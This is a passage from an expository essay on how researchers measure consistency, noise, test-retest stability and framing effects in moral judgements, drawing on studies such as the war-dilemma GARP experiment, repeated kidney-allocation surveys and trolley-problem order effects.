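The simplest measure of inconsistency is the number of violations, but it can exaggerate how many mistakes a participant made. Guzmán and colleagues count one violation for each contradictory pair of outcomes in a cycle, and one for each outcome in the cycle, because the cycle ranks it above itself. In one of their examples, a single cycle of five outcomes produces 15 violations, though the participant may have made only one careless choice. The smallest number of choices that would have to change to remove every cycle gives a better idea of how many mistakes she made, and finding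 it also leads to methods for repairing inconsistent answers.

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how much one would have to shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. An index of 1 means the choices are consistent or a tiny change would make them so, and lower values mean more serious violations.

The participant in the war dilemma has an index of about 0.86. When sparing each civilian means giving up 3.5 soldiers, sparing 2 million civilians uses the whole budget of 7 million soldiers' lives. Saving 6 million soldiers and sparing no civilians would have used only six sevenths of it, or 86 per cent. If the budget had been slightly smaller than that, this outcome would not have been available to her, and her choice would not have been evidence of how she ranked it. Without that evidence, the link in line 4 would be gone, and so would the contradiction.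 The other link is much harder to break, because with 6 million soldiers at risk, the outcome she ranked lower would have used only half the budget. The index depends on the weaker link because breaking either one removes the contradiction.

The index has no natural threshold that separates a slip from a serious inconsistency. Varian suggested 0.95, and Andreoni and Miller adopted it when they tested whether generosity is consistent. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student, and varied the price of giving. In one decision, each of 40 tokens was worth three points to the student who kept it or one point to the recipient. In another, the values were reversed. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision, paying ten cents per point.

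Eighteen students violated at least one version of the axiom. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change to their choices would have removed the violations of GARP. Only three had an index below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. Students were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same amount of money, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them.

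### How easily random answers pass

A low number of violations is weak evidence of consistency if the test is easy to pass. Two budgets can produce a contradiction only if they cross, meaning each includes options the other does not. If one budget is more generous in every respect, almost any pair of choices will pass.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how demanding a test is. The researcher simulates people who choose at random from each budget and reports what share of them violate GARP. Most of Andreoni and Miller's students made eight decisions, and 78 per cent of simulated random choosers failed the test on those budgets. The researchers added three more budgets in their last session, which raised the figure to 95 per cent. They also cite an experiment on consumer goods in which only 49 per cent of random choosers would have failed, so a participant who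 passed did no better than about half of the random choosers.

Completely random choice is a low standard, however, because nobody expects participants to ignore the options. Andreoni and Miller therefore made a harder comparison, using artificial participants whose decisions were each taken from a different, randomly selected student. They responded to the cost of giving as the students did on average, but their choices came from many people's rankings instead of one. On the original eight budgets, 76 per cent of these artificial participants violated the axioms, so the students' consistency was not just a result of everyone giving more when giving was cheap.

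### What participants did in the war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults through an online platform in 2016. Each answered 21 scenarios in random order, then the same 21 about a slightly different war. Every participant saw a baseline version and one of two variants. In the baseline, the civilians of country B had opposed the war, and both armies had forced their soldiers to join. In one variant the civilians had supported the war, and in the other the soldiers had volunteered. The researchers call these versions "frames", but whether people consented to a war is morally relevant, so a change of answer between versions is not a framing effect.

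Seventy-one per cent of participants chose an outcome between the two extremes at least once, even though six of the 21 scenarios offered only the extremes. In the baseline version, 64 per cent compromised at least once, 17 per cent always saved all the soldiers, 14 per cent always spared all the civilians, and 6 per cent switched between the extremes.

In the baseline, 71 per cent of participants had no GARP violations, compared with 77 and 78 per cent in the two variants. The scenarios allow up to 152 violations, and simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61. The researchers also used the same method of mixing many people's answers to simulate participants who responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian exactly as real people did on average. These simulated participants had a median of 45 violations. The table gives the results for the baseline version.

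| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Participants who switched between extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: average response to the scenarios | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

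In the last and most demanding comparison, the researchers took participants who had no violations and changed one of their 21 choices at random. Only 39 per cent of these altered records stayed free of violations, compared with 59 per cent of the unaltered records of participants who compromised. Many participants therefore seem to have completed all 21 scenarios without a slip that mattered, although the researchers had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

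The results for participants who compromised are better evidence than the overall pass rates, which still include many people who could not have failed. Someone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, satisfies GARP whatever the numbers are. In the baseline version, these people account for 31 percentage points of the 71 per cent pass rate. They also explain most of the difference between the versions. When the soldiers had volunteered, 46 per cent of participants always chose the same extreme, which raised the overall pass rate. Participants who compromised were about as consistent as before, with 58 per cent having no violations, compared with 59 per cent in the baseline version.

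Switching between extremes can also be consistent. A participant who thinks one civilian's life matters as much as three soldiers' should spare all the civilians when each civilian death would save fewer than three soldiers, and sacrifice them all when it would save more than three. A single ranking explains her answers, even though they would look erratic to someone who saw only whether she had followed the rule against killing civilians.

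### How the weights changed with consent

The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave to each group by fitting one function to the average answers. The function has two parameters. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. The other parameter, σ, describes how strongly people respond when it becomes cheaper to save soldiers. Its estimated value was close to 2 in all three versions, and if it is exactly 2, the function is:

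v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here v is how right an outcome feels, c is the number of surviving civilians, and s is the number of surviving soldiers. The square roots favour compromise because each additional life saved in a group adds a little less to v than the one before.

The weight on civilians was 0.61 in the baseline version, where neither group had consented to the war. It fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers at risk and 1.5 soldiers saved per civilian, the fitted function implies saving about 2.9 million soldiers in the baseline version, 3.6 million if the civilians had supported the war and 1.6 million if the soldiers had volunteered.

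These weights are averages across people who disagreed sharply, so they don't describe any one person's values. They do show a weight changing with context. Seventy-eight per cent of participants gave different answers in their two versions, and about half of those participants had no violations in either version. A program that looked for one ranking across all 42 of a participant's answers could report contradictions where the participant had only taken consent into account.

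But separating the versions could let a researcher explain every contradiction by saying that the situation had changed, and then no set of choices would count as inconsistent. Guzmán and colleagues therefore specified which changes would make moral sense. Compared with the baseline, people who had consented to the war should suffer the same harm or more, and people who had not should suffer the same or less. Sixty-nine per cent of participants followed this pattern in all 21 scenarios, as did 62 per cent of those who had not chosen the same extreme throughout. Fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated participants with average responses did.

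### The dispute with Joshua Greene

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement. According to this theory, people have an emotional response against harming an innocent person and use slower reasoning to add up the costs and benefits. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that some dilemmas feel intractable because the two processes produce absolute demands, which people can't weigh against each other as they do ordinary preferences. They described the idea as speculative and called for a test.

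If people cannot weigh the demands, they should always choose an extreme, apart from the occasional misclick. But in each version, 85 per cent of the participants who compromised did so at least three times, and they chose a compromise in 58 per cent of the scenarios that offered one. The researchers also simulated people who intended to choose extremes and compromised by accident. Random answers produce the most violations when someone compromises six or seven times. Among those who compromised that often, 90 per cent of the real people in the baseline version had seven violations or fewer, compared with 27 per cent of the simulated ones.

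In a 2023 letter to the same journal, Greene objected that his theory, in the words of the letter's title, "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". He also argued that the theory allows people to respond to incentives, and cited his research with Amitai Shenhav on how people integrate the two kinds of response. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe this work as an "integrative" theory of what this region at the front of the brain does when people face such dilemmas.

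In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) say that the letter misses their main point, which is that the theory cannot explain why people's compromises are consistent with one another. They argue that responding to incentives is not enough to produce this consistency, since the simulated participants had a median of 45 violations. They add that the integrative version is too vague to predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice and includes no process for finding the best option.

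The reply is right that a theory has to explain the consistency as well as the compromises, but it goes too far in claiming that no version of the dual-process theory can. An emotional process could supply the value of sparing civilians and a reasoning process the value of saving soldiers, with the brain adding the two. If each additional life counted for a little less and the weights stayed the same across scenarios, people would compromise and satisfy GARP. The data are strong evidence against the idea that people cannot weigh the two demands, but they can't show how many processes are involved.

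Consistent answers alone do not show that someone was answering intuitively. Guzmán and colleagues argue that participants must have relied on intuition, because conscious reasoning would require them to remember up to 435 comparisons. They claim that the only conscious way to guarantee consistency is to choose the same extreme every time. But if every point on the budget line were available, someone could also spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers in every scenario. She would never violate GARP, because this rule always picks the outcome with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, and she wouldn't have to remember any comparisons. Participants' average answers did not follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

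The theory is still disputed. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, accepts that it needs revision but maintains that it gets much right. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, published in December 2025, questions the basic claim that two competing systems produce moral judgements. For modelling a person's values, it matters more that most participants made stable trade-offs between the two groups' lives, at least for the length of a survey.

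### What a consistent set of choices leaves open

People who know how the test works can pass it by avoiding difficult choices. When William Harbaugh and colleagues tested children's choices between snacks, they couldn't use economists as a comparison group because many chose the same extreme every time and later admitted that they wanted to avoid "embarrassing" violations. A respondent who wants to look principled could do the same in a moral survey without showing any violations. Reporting results separately for people who chose intermediate options, as Guzmán and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem.

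The war dilemma is also hypothetical, and participants received a dollar for about 15 minutes of work. Andreoni and Miller's students were just as consistent with real money at stake, so consistency doesn't disappear when choices have consequences. But those students were deciding how much to keep for themselves. Many may have thought they ought to give more than they did, so what they preferred may differ from what they judged to be right.

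A person can rank outcomes consistently and still fail the test, because GARP usually assumes that more is better. Andreoni and Miller found that this is not true of everyone. In their last session, they gave students fixed numbers of points and let them decide how much each point was worth. For example, a student might have 10 points while the other person had 130. At ten cents a point, she would get $1 and the other person $13. If she lowered the value to six cents, they would get 60 cents and $7.80. Nearly a quarter of the students were willing to lose money to reduce someone else's payment. Such choices can follow a consistent ranking, but not one in which more for both people is always better. Similarly, a participant in the war dilemma could have consistent preferences and still fail the test if she cared about sharing the losses evenly between civilians and soldiers. It is also disputed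 whether a rational person's preferences must be transitive at all, as Temkin's examples show.

Passing the test doesn't show that a ranking is morally defensible. Suppose the kidney respondent always prefers patients of her own ethnic group and, within each group, the patient in whom the kidney would last longest. She would never produce a cycle, however many pairs she saw. The test can also miss a framing effect if the loaded wording never varies, because the choices can still be consistent with one another. Guzmán and colleagues point out in their supplement that rational choice theory concerns how people choose given their preferences, whatever those preferences are.

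A single session also can't show how long a ranking lasts. Guzmán and colleagues think that people construct a ranking of outcomes for the situation in front of them, then discard it or gradually forget it. If they are right, a participant could answer all 21 scenarios without contradiction in two sessions a month apart, yet give noticeably different answers each time.

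## What happens when people answer the same moral question again

A person whose choices fit one ranking today may still answer differently next week. The simplest test is to ask her exactly the same question again. The patients and their circumstances are then identical, so a morally relevant difference between the cases can't explain a changed answer. But people sometimes misread or misclick, so some answers will change even when people's values haven't.

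### A fixed preference with occasional errors

In the simplest model of noise, a person has a fixed preference and answers against it with probability e, independently each time. Suppose the kidney respondent prefers patient A to patient B and sees the pair twice. Her answers differ if she errs only the first time or only the second. Each of these has probability e(1 − e), so the total is 2e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10 per cent, her answers differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time.

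Disagreement is nearly twice as common as error because either answer can be the wrong one. This matters when comparing studies, because some researchers report how often two answers differ, while others report how often a person departs from her usual answer, a rate close to e. The same respondent could score 18 per cent on the first measure and 10 per cent on the second.

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, points out that an "error" can happen because a person misreads the problem, misremembers the information, combines it badly, forgets what she decided or presses the wrong key. He traces this family of models to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who studied choices between gambles in 1971.

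### Telling error, indifference and change apart

We can't tell from two answers alone why they differ, but we may be able to from a longer record, especially if each session includes the question twice. In Birnbaum's version of the model, a person's true preference may change between sessions but not within one, so any disagreement within a session comes from error. Its probability is 2e(1 − e), where e is the chance of error in each answer, whichever patient the person prefers that day. Disagreement between sessions can also come from a change in preference.

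In two of Birnbaum's examples, a person picks B in about 60 per cent of answers. The first person always prefers B but errs 40 per cent of the time. The second prefers B in 63 per cent of sessions and errs 11 per cent of the time. Only the second agrees with herself much more often within a session than between sessions. The table compares these two people with three others, and assumes that the second person's preferences in different sessions are independent.

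| Respondent | Disagreement within a session | Disagreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, 10% error | 18% | 18% |
| Fixed preference, 40% error | 48% | 48% |
| Indifferent, picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Preference varies by session, 11% error | 20% | 48% |
| One lasting change, no errors | 0% | 100% across the change, otherwise 0% |

A lasting change also makes answers disagree more often as the gap between sessions grows. Birnbaum imagines someone who picks A both times in each of the first eight sessions and B both times in each of the next twelve. The overall tally of 60 per cent for B doesn't show that she never contradicts herself within a session. Something close to this happened in experiments by Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra, where some people reversed every one of 20 choices from one block of questions to another, which random error would almost never produce.

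Indifference is harder to identify, because a person who picks at random looks like someone with a very high error rate. Repeating the question with a small improvement to one option can help tell them apart. Gradual change is also hard to identify. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model preferences that drift over time, with random error in the responses. Measuring these things in one person takes a lot of data. For *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), Birnbaum presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Researchers who study moral judgement have worked with much less data per person.

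### Six dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) retested people on six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one person's death so that five others live. They recruited 461 people, most of them British, of whom 288 passed the attention checks and returned six to eight days later. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

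The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 would mean that the ratings lined up perfectly. Ratings changed 49 per cent of the time (30 to 56 per cent, depending on the dilemma). Many of these changes only made an opinion stronger or weaker, but 14 per cent of ratings (range 8 to 20 per cent) crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. These reversals covered 3.6 points on average, so most were more than small shifts around "Neither".

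The correlation is a poor guide to how often individuals changed sides. A dilemma about organ transplants had one of the lower correlations, 0.61, but also the fewest reversals, 8 per cent. This is probably because most people gave similar answers to it, and a correlation tends to be low when answers vary little between people.

An error rate of 7 to 8 per cent would be enough to produce reversals 14 per cent of the time. Alternatively, participants may have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for a reason. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session and analysed the answers of 241 people. A change made for a reason should usually last, but the odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were almost five times as high for people who had already reversed their answer to that dilemma as for people who had not.

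The simple noise model predicts this kind of pattern. If a person changed her answer because of an error, the error was equally likely to be in the first or second session. If it was in the second, she will probably return to her first answer in the third. About half of those who changed through error should therefore change their answer in the third session, compared with about 8 per cent of those who gave the same answer twice. People would also reverse their answers repeatedly on dilemmas they find closely balanced.

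Participants' own reports support this. Sixteen per cent said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two sessions. This figure is rough because people are not always aware of why their judgements change. More than half of the participants reversed at least one rating, but most of those reversed only one or two, so the reversals did not come from a few careless participants.

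The evidence that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected doesn't clearly show that general principles are steadier than verdicts on difficult cases. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with short moral statements, and groups the answers into five areas such as fairness and loyalty. One team found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 between two rounds of the questionnaire, while another found 0.46 to 0.75. These studies used different scales and intervals, so their results can only be compared roughly. Still, when a principle and a case judgement conflict, an analyst should not assume that the principle is more stable.

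### The same kidney patients in up to ten sessions

Asking a question twice can show that a person's answer changed, but not which answer is typical of them. The noise model needs a long record of each person's answers, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* comes closer to providing one. It reports two experiments in which people compared pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs were repeated in every session, and in the second experiment those six appeared twice per session. The researchers kept only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

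Response stability is the share of times that a person gives her most frequent answer to a repeated pair of patients. In the second experiment, it averaged at least 99 per cent for three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and between 86 and 88 per cent for three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. The patients also differed in weight and number of elderly dependents. A respondent with a stability of 86 per cent on such a pair would give different answers about 24 per cent of the time if she saw it twice.

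Carelessness does not seem to explain much of this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time on any repeated pair. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. The number of differences between the patients mattered little, since one pair that differed in all five respects had a stability of 99 per cent.

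How close the decision was mattered more. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weighted features to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, people were more stable when their own scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Some people may have been indifferent when the scores were close, so their answers varied even though they followed the same rule. The patients still have a great deal at stake in those choices.

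The researchers also checked whether each person's rule changed between sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and measured how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. In the second experiment, these models agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of different people, fitted to all of their sessions, agreed on 73 per cent. Even a perfectly consistent person would not reach 100 per cent, because 60 answers do not determine a rule exactly. The researchers therefore simulated participants whose rules never changed, and models of the same simulated participant agreed on 89 per cent of pairs.

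The researchers took the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But their simulated participants never made mistakes. A real person who follows one rule but errs on a tenth of her answers would also produce models that disagree more, so some or all of the gap could be noise.

### A larger study with graded difficulty

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and excluded those who failed attention checks, which left 1,227. The results cover only the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. People who keep returning to a survey may be more conscientious than those who drop out, so the general public could be less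 stable than this group.

Each session again had 60 pairs. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, at three levels of difficulty:

- In the two easiest pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other.
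- In two harder pairs, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal.
- In the two pairs with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

In one of the last two, patient A had waited longer, would work more hours, had a healthier weight and had no criminal record. Patient B had more children, would gain more years of life, did not drink and was less likely to reject the kidney.

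The measure of response stability was the same as before. If someone saw a pair ten times and picked A eight times, her stability was 80 per cent. The score cannot fall below 50 per cent, and with so few repetitions, guessing produces an average above that. A person who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would score about 66 per cent on average.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. A person with a fixed error rate of 6 per cent would answer the same pair differently on two occasions about 11 per cent of the time, and a person with a rate of 20 per cent would do so about 32 per cent of the time. Some of the changes may have been framing effects rather than random error, because the researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions at each presentation.

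Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable on difficult pairs, among people who spread their weight over more features and, to a modest degree, among people who took longer to answer. They counted a pair as more difficult the closer a person's scores for the two patients were. They calculated these scores from weights fitted to the pairs that did not repeat, so changing an answer on a repeated pair could not make that pair count as difficult.

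The link between instability and how people deliberate only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that instability is not just random noise. The results count against careless clicking and against a single error rate for every question, but they are compatible with a fixed preference and an error rate that varies between questions. If errors become more common as two patients' scores get closer, random noise will also be related to difficulty, and close decisions tend to take longer.

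### Simpler rules or random variation

To look for changes in the underlying rule, the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Their measure, model stability, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (correlation −0.12). Random error with a constant rate would not depend on the gap, so this is some evidence of real change, though the relationship is weak. A more direct check would compare disagreement within sessions with disagreement between them, as Birnbaum recommends. The questions came up twice per session, but the stability score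 pools the answers from all sessions.

Keswani and colleagues then split participants into four groups, divided at the median on each measure. For each group, they used entropy to track how widely people spread their weight across the eight features. Entropy is zero when one feature has all the weight and highest when all eight are weighted equally.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Spread of weight across features |
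|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Narrow, and narrower over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Wider at first, then narrower |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Wide throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Widest, with large shifts in the weights |

People with stable answers tended to simplify, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, even when this made their later models differ from their earlier ones. Random errors at a constant rate should not push the weights in one direction like this. However, people may have made fewer errors as they got used to the task. That would have shrunk stray weights on features they never cared about, making their rule seem simpler when only their accuracy had improved.

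Among people with unstable answers, the 55 whose models stayed the same seem to have used a complicated rule throughout and wavered on close decisions. The model weights of the other 153 changed a great deal from session to session. The researchers suggest that these people may have treated each case separately or answered more randomly. They also answered faster than the 55, which fits random answering better. Random answers alone would make the fitted weights change a lot between sessions. The total shift in their weights rose steeply over the sessions, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the measure adds up squared changes and so can never fall.

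Instability also limits how well anyone can predict a person's choices. When the researchers trained a small neural network on some of each participant's answers and tested it on others, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of that gap is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a question only 80 per cent of the time and departs from it at random, no model of her values can predict her answer more than 80 per cent of the time.

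### Why choices cannot show which changes are legitimate

Even when someone has clearly changed the rule they use to decide, it can be unclear whether their earlier or later answers better represent their values. Suppose the kidney respondent considers all eight features in her first session, but by the fifth she looks almost only at how many years of life each patient would gain. If she has got tired of reading the descriptions, her early answers represent her better, and someone modelling her values should give the later ones less weight. But if she has discovered, by making many choices, that she cares most about years of life, her later answers are the ones to keep. Keswani and colleagues discuss both possibilities and point out that the same series of choices fits either.

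The same problem arises for people who keep using many features and changing their answers. They may not have settled views yet, which would be a reason to show them more cases before drawing conclusions. But they may also believe that a decision this serious calls for fresh thought every time. In that case, someone could point out the conflict without assuming that either answer is a mistake.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because a choice records which patient someone picked but not why. The researchers recommend collecting reasons as well. Those reasons also need checking, since people in this study who relied on few features still tended to say that many had mattered. An easier test for boredom would be to offer the respondent a shorter session after a long break, or ask her to explain a few of her choices. If she starts using the neglected features again, her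 simpler rule was probably a shortcut.

### When two ways of asking disagree

Researchers also compare different ways of asking about the same preference, and noise in the answers can then produce a mismatch that looks systematic. In 1971 experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often chose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier bet. Many psychologists have taken such reversals as evidence that people have no stable preferences and construct them when asked.

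*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this inconsistency could happen with stable preferences. It compares choices with valuations, in which a person states the amount that would make two options equally good. The data come from gambles for money, but the reasoning applies to any comparison of two options.

Suppose the kidney respondent thinks that a heavy drinker has the stronger claim only if he would gain over five years more than the other patient. In a valuation question, she states how many extra years would make the two claims equal. Her true answer is five, but her stated answers vary around it with a standard deviation of two years. In a choice question, she is told that the drinker would gain eight extra years and picks a patient. She compares eight with a number that also varies around five, but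 picking a patient is harder for her, so the standard deviation is six years.

If both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, her valuations imply that the drinker should get the kidney 93 per cent of the time, but she picks him only 69 per cent of the time, so she seems harsher on drinkers when she has to choose. If the drinker would gain only two extra years, her valuations imply he should get it 7 per cent of the time, but she picks him 31 per cent of the time, so she seems more lenient when she chooses. Her values are the same throughout, but choosing is noisier than valuing, which brings her choices closer to an even split.

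If random errors are equally likely in both directions, a person who answers the same question repeatedly will still choose the option they prefer at least half the time. In a group, however, people differ in their preferences and in how noisy their answers are, so the share who choose an option can differ from the share who prefer it by up to 50 percentage points. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around the average and unrelated to noise, the option most people prefer is also the one most people choose.

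O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to 323 earlier experiments. The usual test, which expects the two shares to be equal, rejected stable preferences in 67 per cent of them. When the researchers required only that both shares fall on the same side of one half, the rejection rate dropped to 20 per cent. In 424 further comparisons, where the same people had both made choices and given valuations, the same change lowered the rejection rate from 55 to 12 per cent.

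Passing this easier test is weak evidence of stability, because many unstable populations would pass it too. The researchers could also run a stricter test on the 424 comparisons, because they could link each person's choices to her valuations. They sorted the comparisons into 84 sets and, assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, rejected equal average preferences in about 80 per cent of the sets. Choosing made people more cautious in about half of the sets and less cautious in the rest, so there was no general bias of the kind earlier researchers had described. However, the valuations were noticeably lopsided, so some of the rejections may reflect the bell-curve assumption instead of unstable preferences.

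Noise can therefore explain many differences between group averages, but probably not all the differences within individuals. A researcher would have to ask the kidney respondent both questions several times to find out whether noise explains her answers. If she usually names a figure below eight years, but usually passes over a drinker who would gain eight extra years, symmetric noise around one stable preference cannot explain both.

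## How wording, order and false feedback change moral answers

Someone who gives the same answer every time may still be reacting to the question's wording. To check, researchers write two versions of a case that describe the same facts but differ in a way that should not matter morally, and compare the answers.

The best-known example of a wording effect is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is going to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The programmes have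 the same outcomes in both versions, but 72 per cent of respondents favoured the first programme when they read about lives saved, and 22 per cent did when they read about deaths.

### Two groups or one person

Each person in that experiment saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The results show that wording influenced the group, but not how many people it influenced. The gap of 50 percentage points means that at least 50 per cent of people would change their answer with the wording. The figure would be exactly 50 per cent if wording only ever moved people in one direction. But it could be as high as 94 per cent, if 72 per cent would choose the first programme only when they read about lives saved and another 22 per cent only when they read about deaths. The two groups' results would be the same in either case.

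Showing one person both versions can reveal an inconsistency in her own answers, if we assume that the same facts should get the same verdict. But she may remember her first answer and repeat it, or the comparison may change her view. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of comparison using two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. When they see the cases separately, most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. When participants considered both together, they tended to reject the principle that usually explains the difference, that intending a death is worse than foreseeing it. Switch and Push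 differ in their facts, so they are not two wordings of one case, but the result shows that a side-by-side comparison can lead people to judgements they would not otherwise have made.

People also sometimes give different answers to the same question. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas a week apart with the same wording, 14 per cent of ratings changed sides. A study that shows people two versions of a dilemma therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same version twice.

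In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing on the same people. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some, but not all, moral judgements.

A larger study from 2026, *Fallible but improvable*, asked 1,313 people to rate five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. People initially rated the two cases differently in 62 per cent of pairs, counting even one-point differences. The average gap was about one point across all pairs, and about 1.7 points across the pairs with different ratings. Some of these gaps must be noise, so the 62 per cent reflects inconsistency from all causes, not just framing.

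Some studies compare a person's average answers across many cases instead of her answers to a single case. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, had 37 students read 64 short stories, such as one in which Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. The students first learned either what Steve expected or what happened to Nathan, and then decided how many punishment tokens Steve deserved, from zero to six. In stories where the character meant to cause harm, students gave 3.86 tokens on average if they learned of the intent last and 3.74 if they learned of it earlier. The effect is small, and because each student read each story only once, the study could not detect anyone giving two different verdicts on the same story.

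### Order effects and professional philosophers

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants the same dilemmas but described the options to half of them in terms of killing and to the other half in terms of saving. More people agreed to act when they read about saving. In a second study, the researchers changed the order of the dilemmas. This changed answers to only some dilemmas, including Switch, and only when the preceding dilemmas had similar content.

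Later experiments found that order affected judgments of Switch much more than judgments of Push. In one by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94 per cent of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when Switch came first, but only 78 per cent did after judging Push. Push was acceptable to 48 per cent when it came first and 46 per cent when it followed Switch. Leloup and colleagues describe one explanation, from Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann. On their account, Push is unambiguous because the man has to die for the plan to work. Switch is less clear because the trolley might stop before it hits anyone, so people are more easily influenced by the case they have just judged.

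This kind of order effect may involve some reasoning. A person who has just condemned killing one to save five in Push may notice that Switch also involves killing one to save five, and judge it more harshly for that reason. But her view still depends on the arbitrary order of the questions. If she had seen Switch first, she might have approved of it and never reconsidered.

Some philosophers replied that results from untrained people reveal little about experts, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses under the name "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by giving the same dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair of cases concerned a person who dies because someone takes away their oxygen or because someone does not give them any. Participants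 rated each case separately, and the researchers counted how many gave both the same rating. Afterwards, participants also said whether they accepted a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, on which killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected the percentages:

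| Group | Rated taking and not giving oxygen the same: taking first / not giving first | Accepted double effect: side-effect cases first / means cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% / 37% | 46% / 53% |
| Academics in other fields | 18% / 34% | 51% / 55% (not significant) |
| Philosophers | 17% / 29% | 62% / 46% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20% / 29% (not significant) | 59% / 40% (not significant) |

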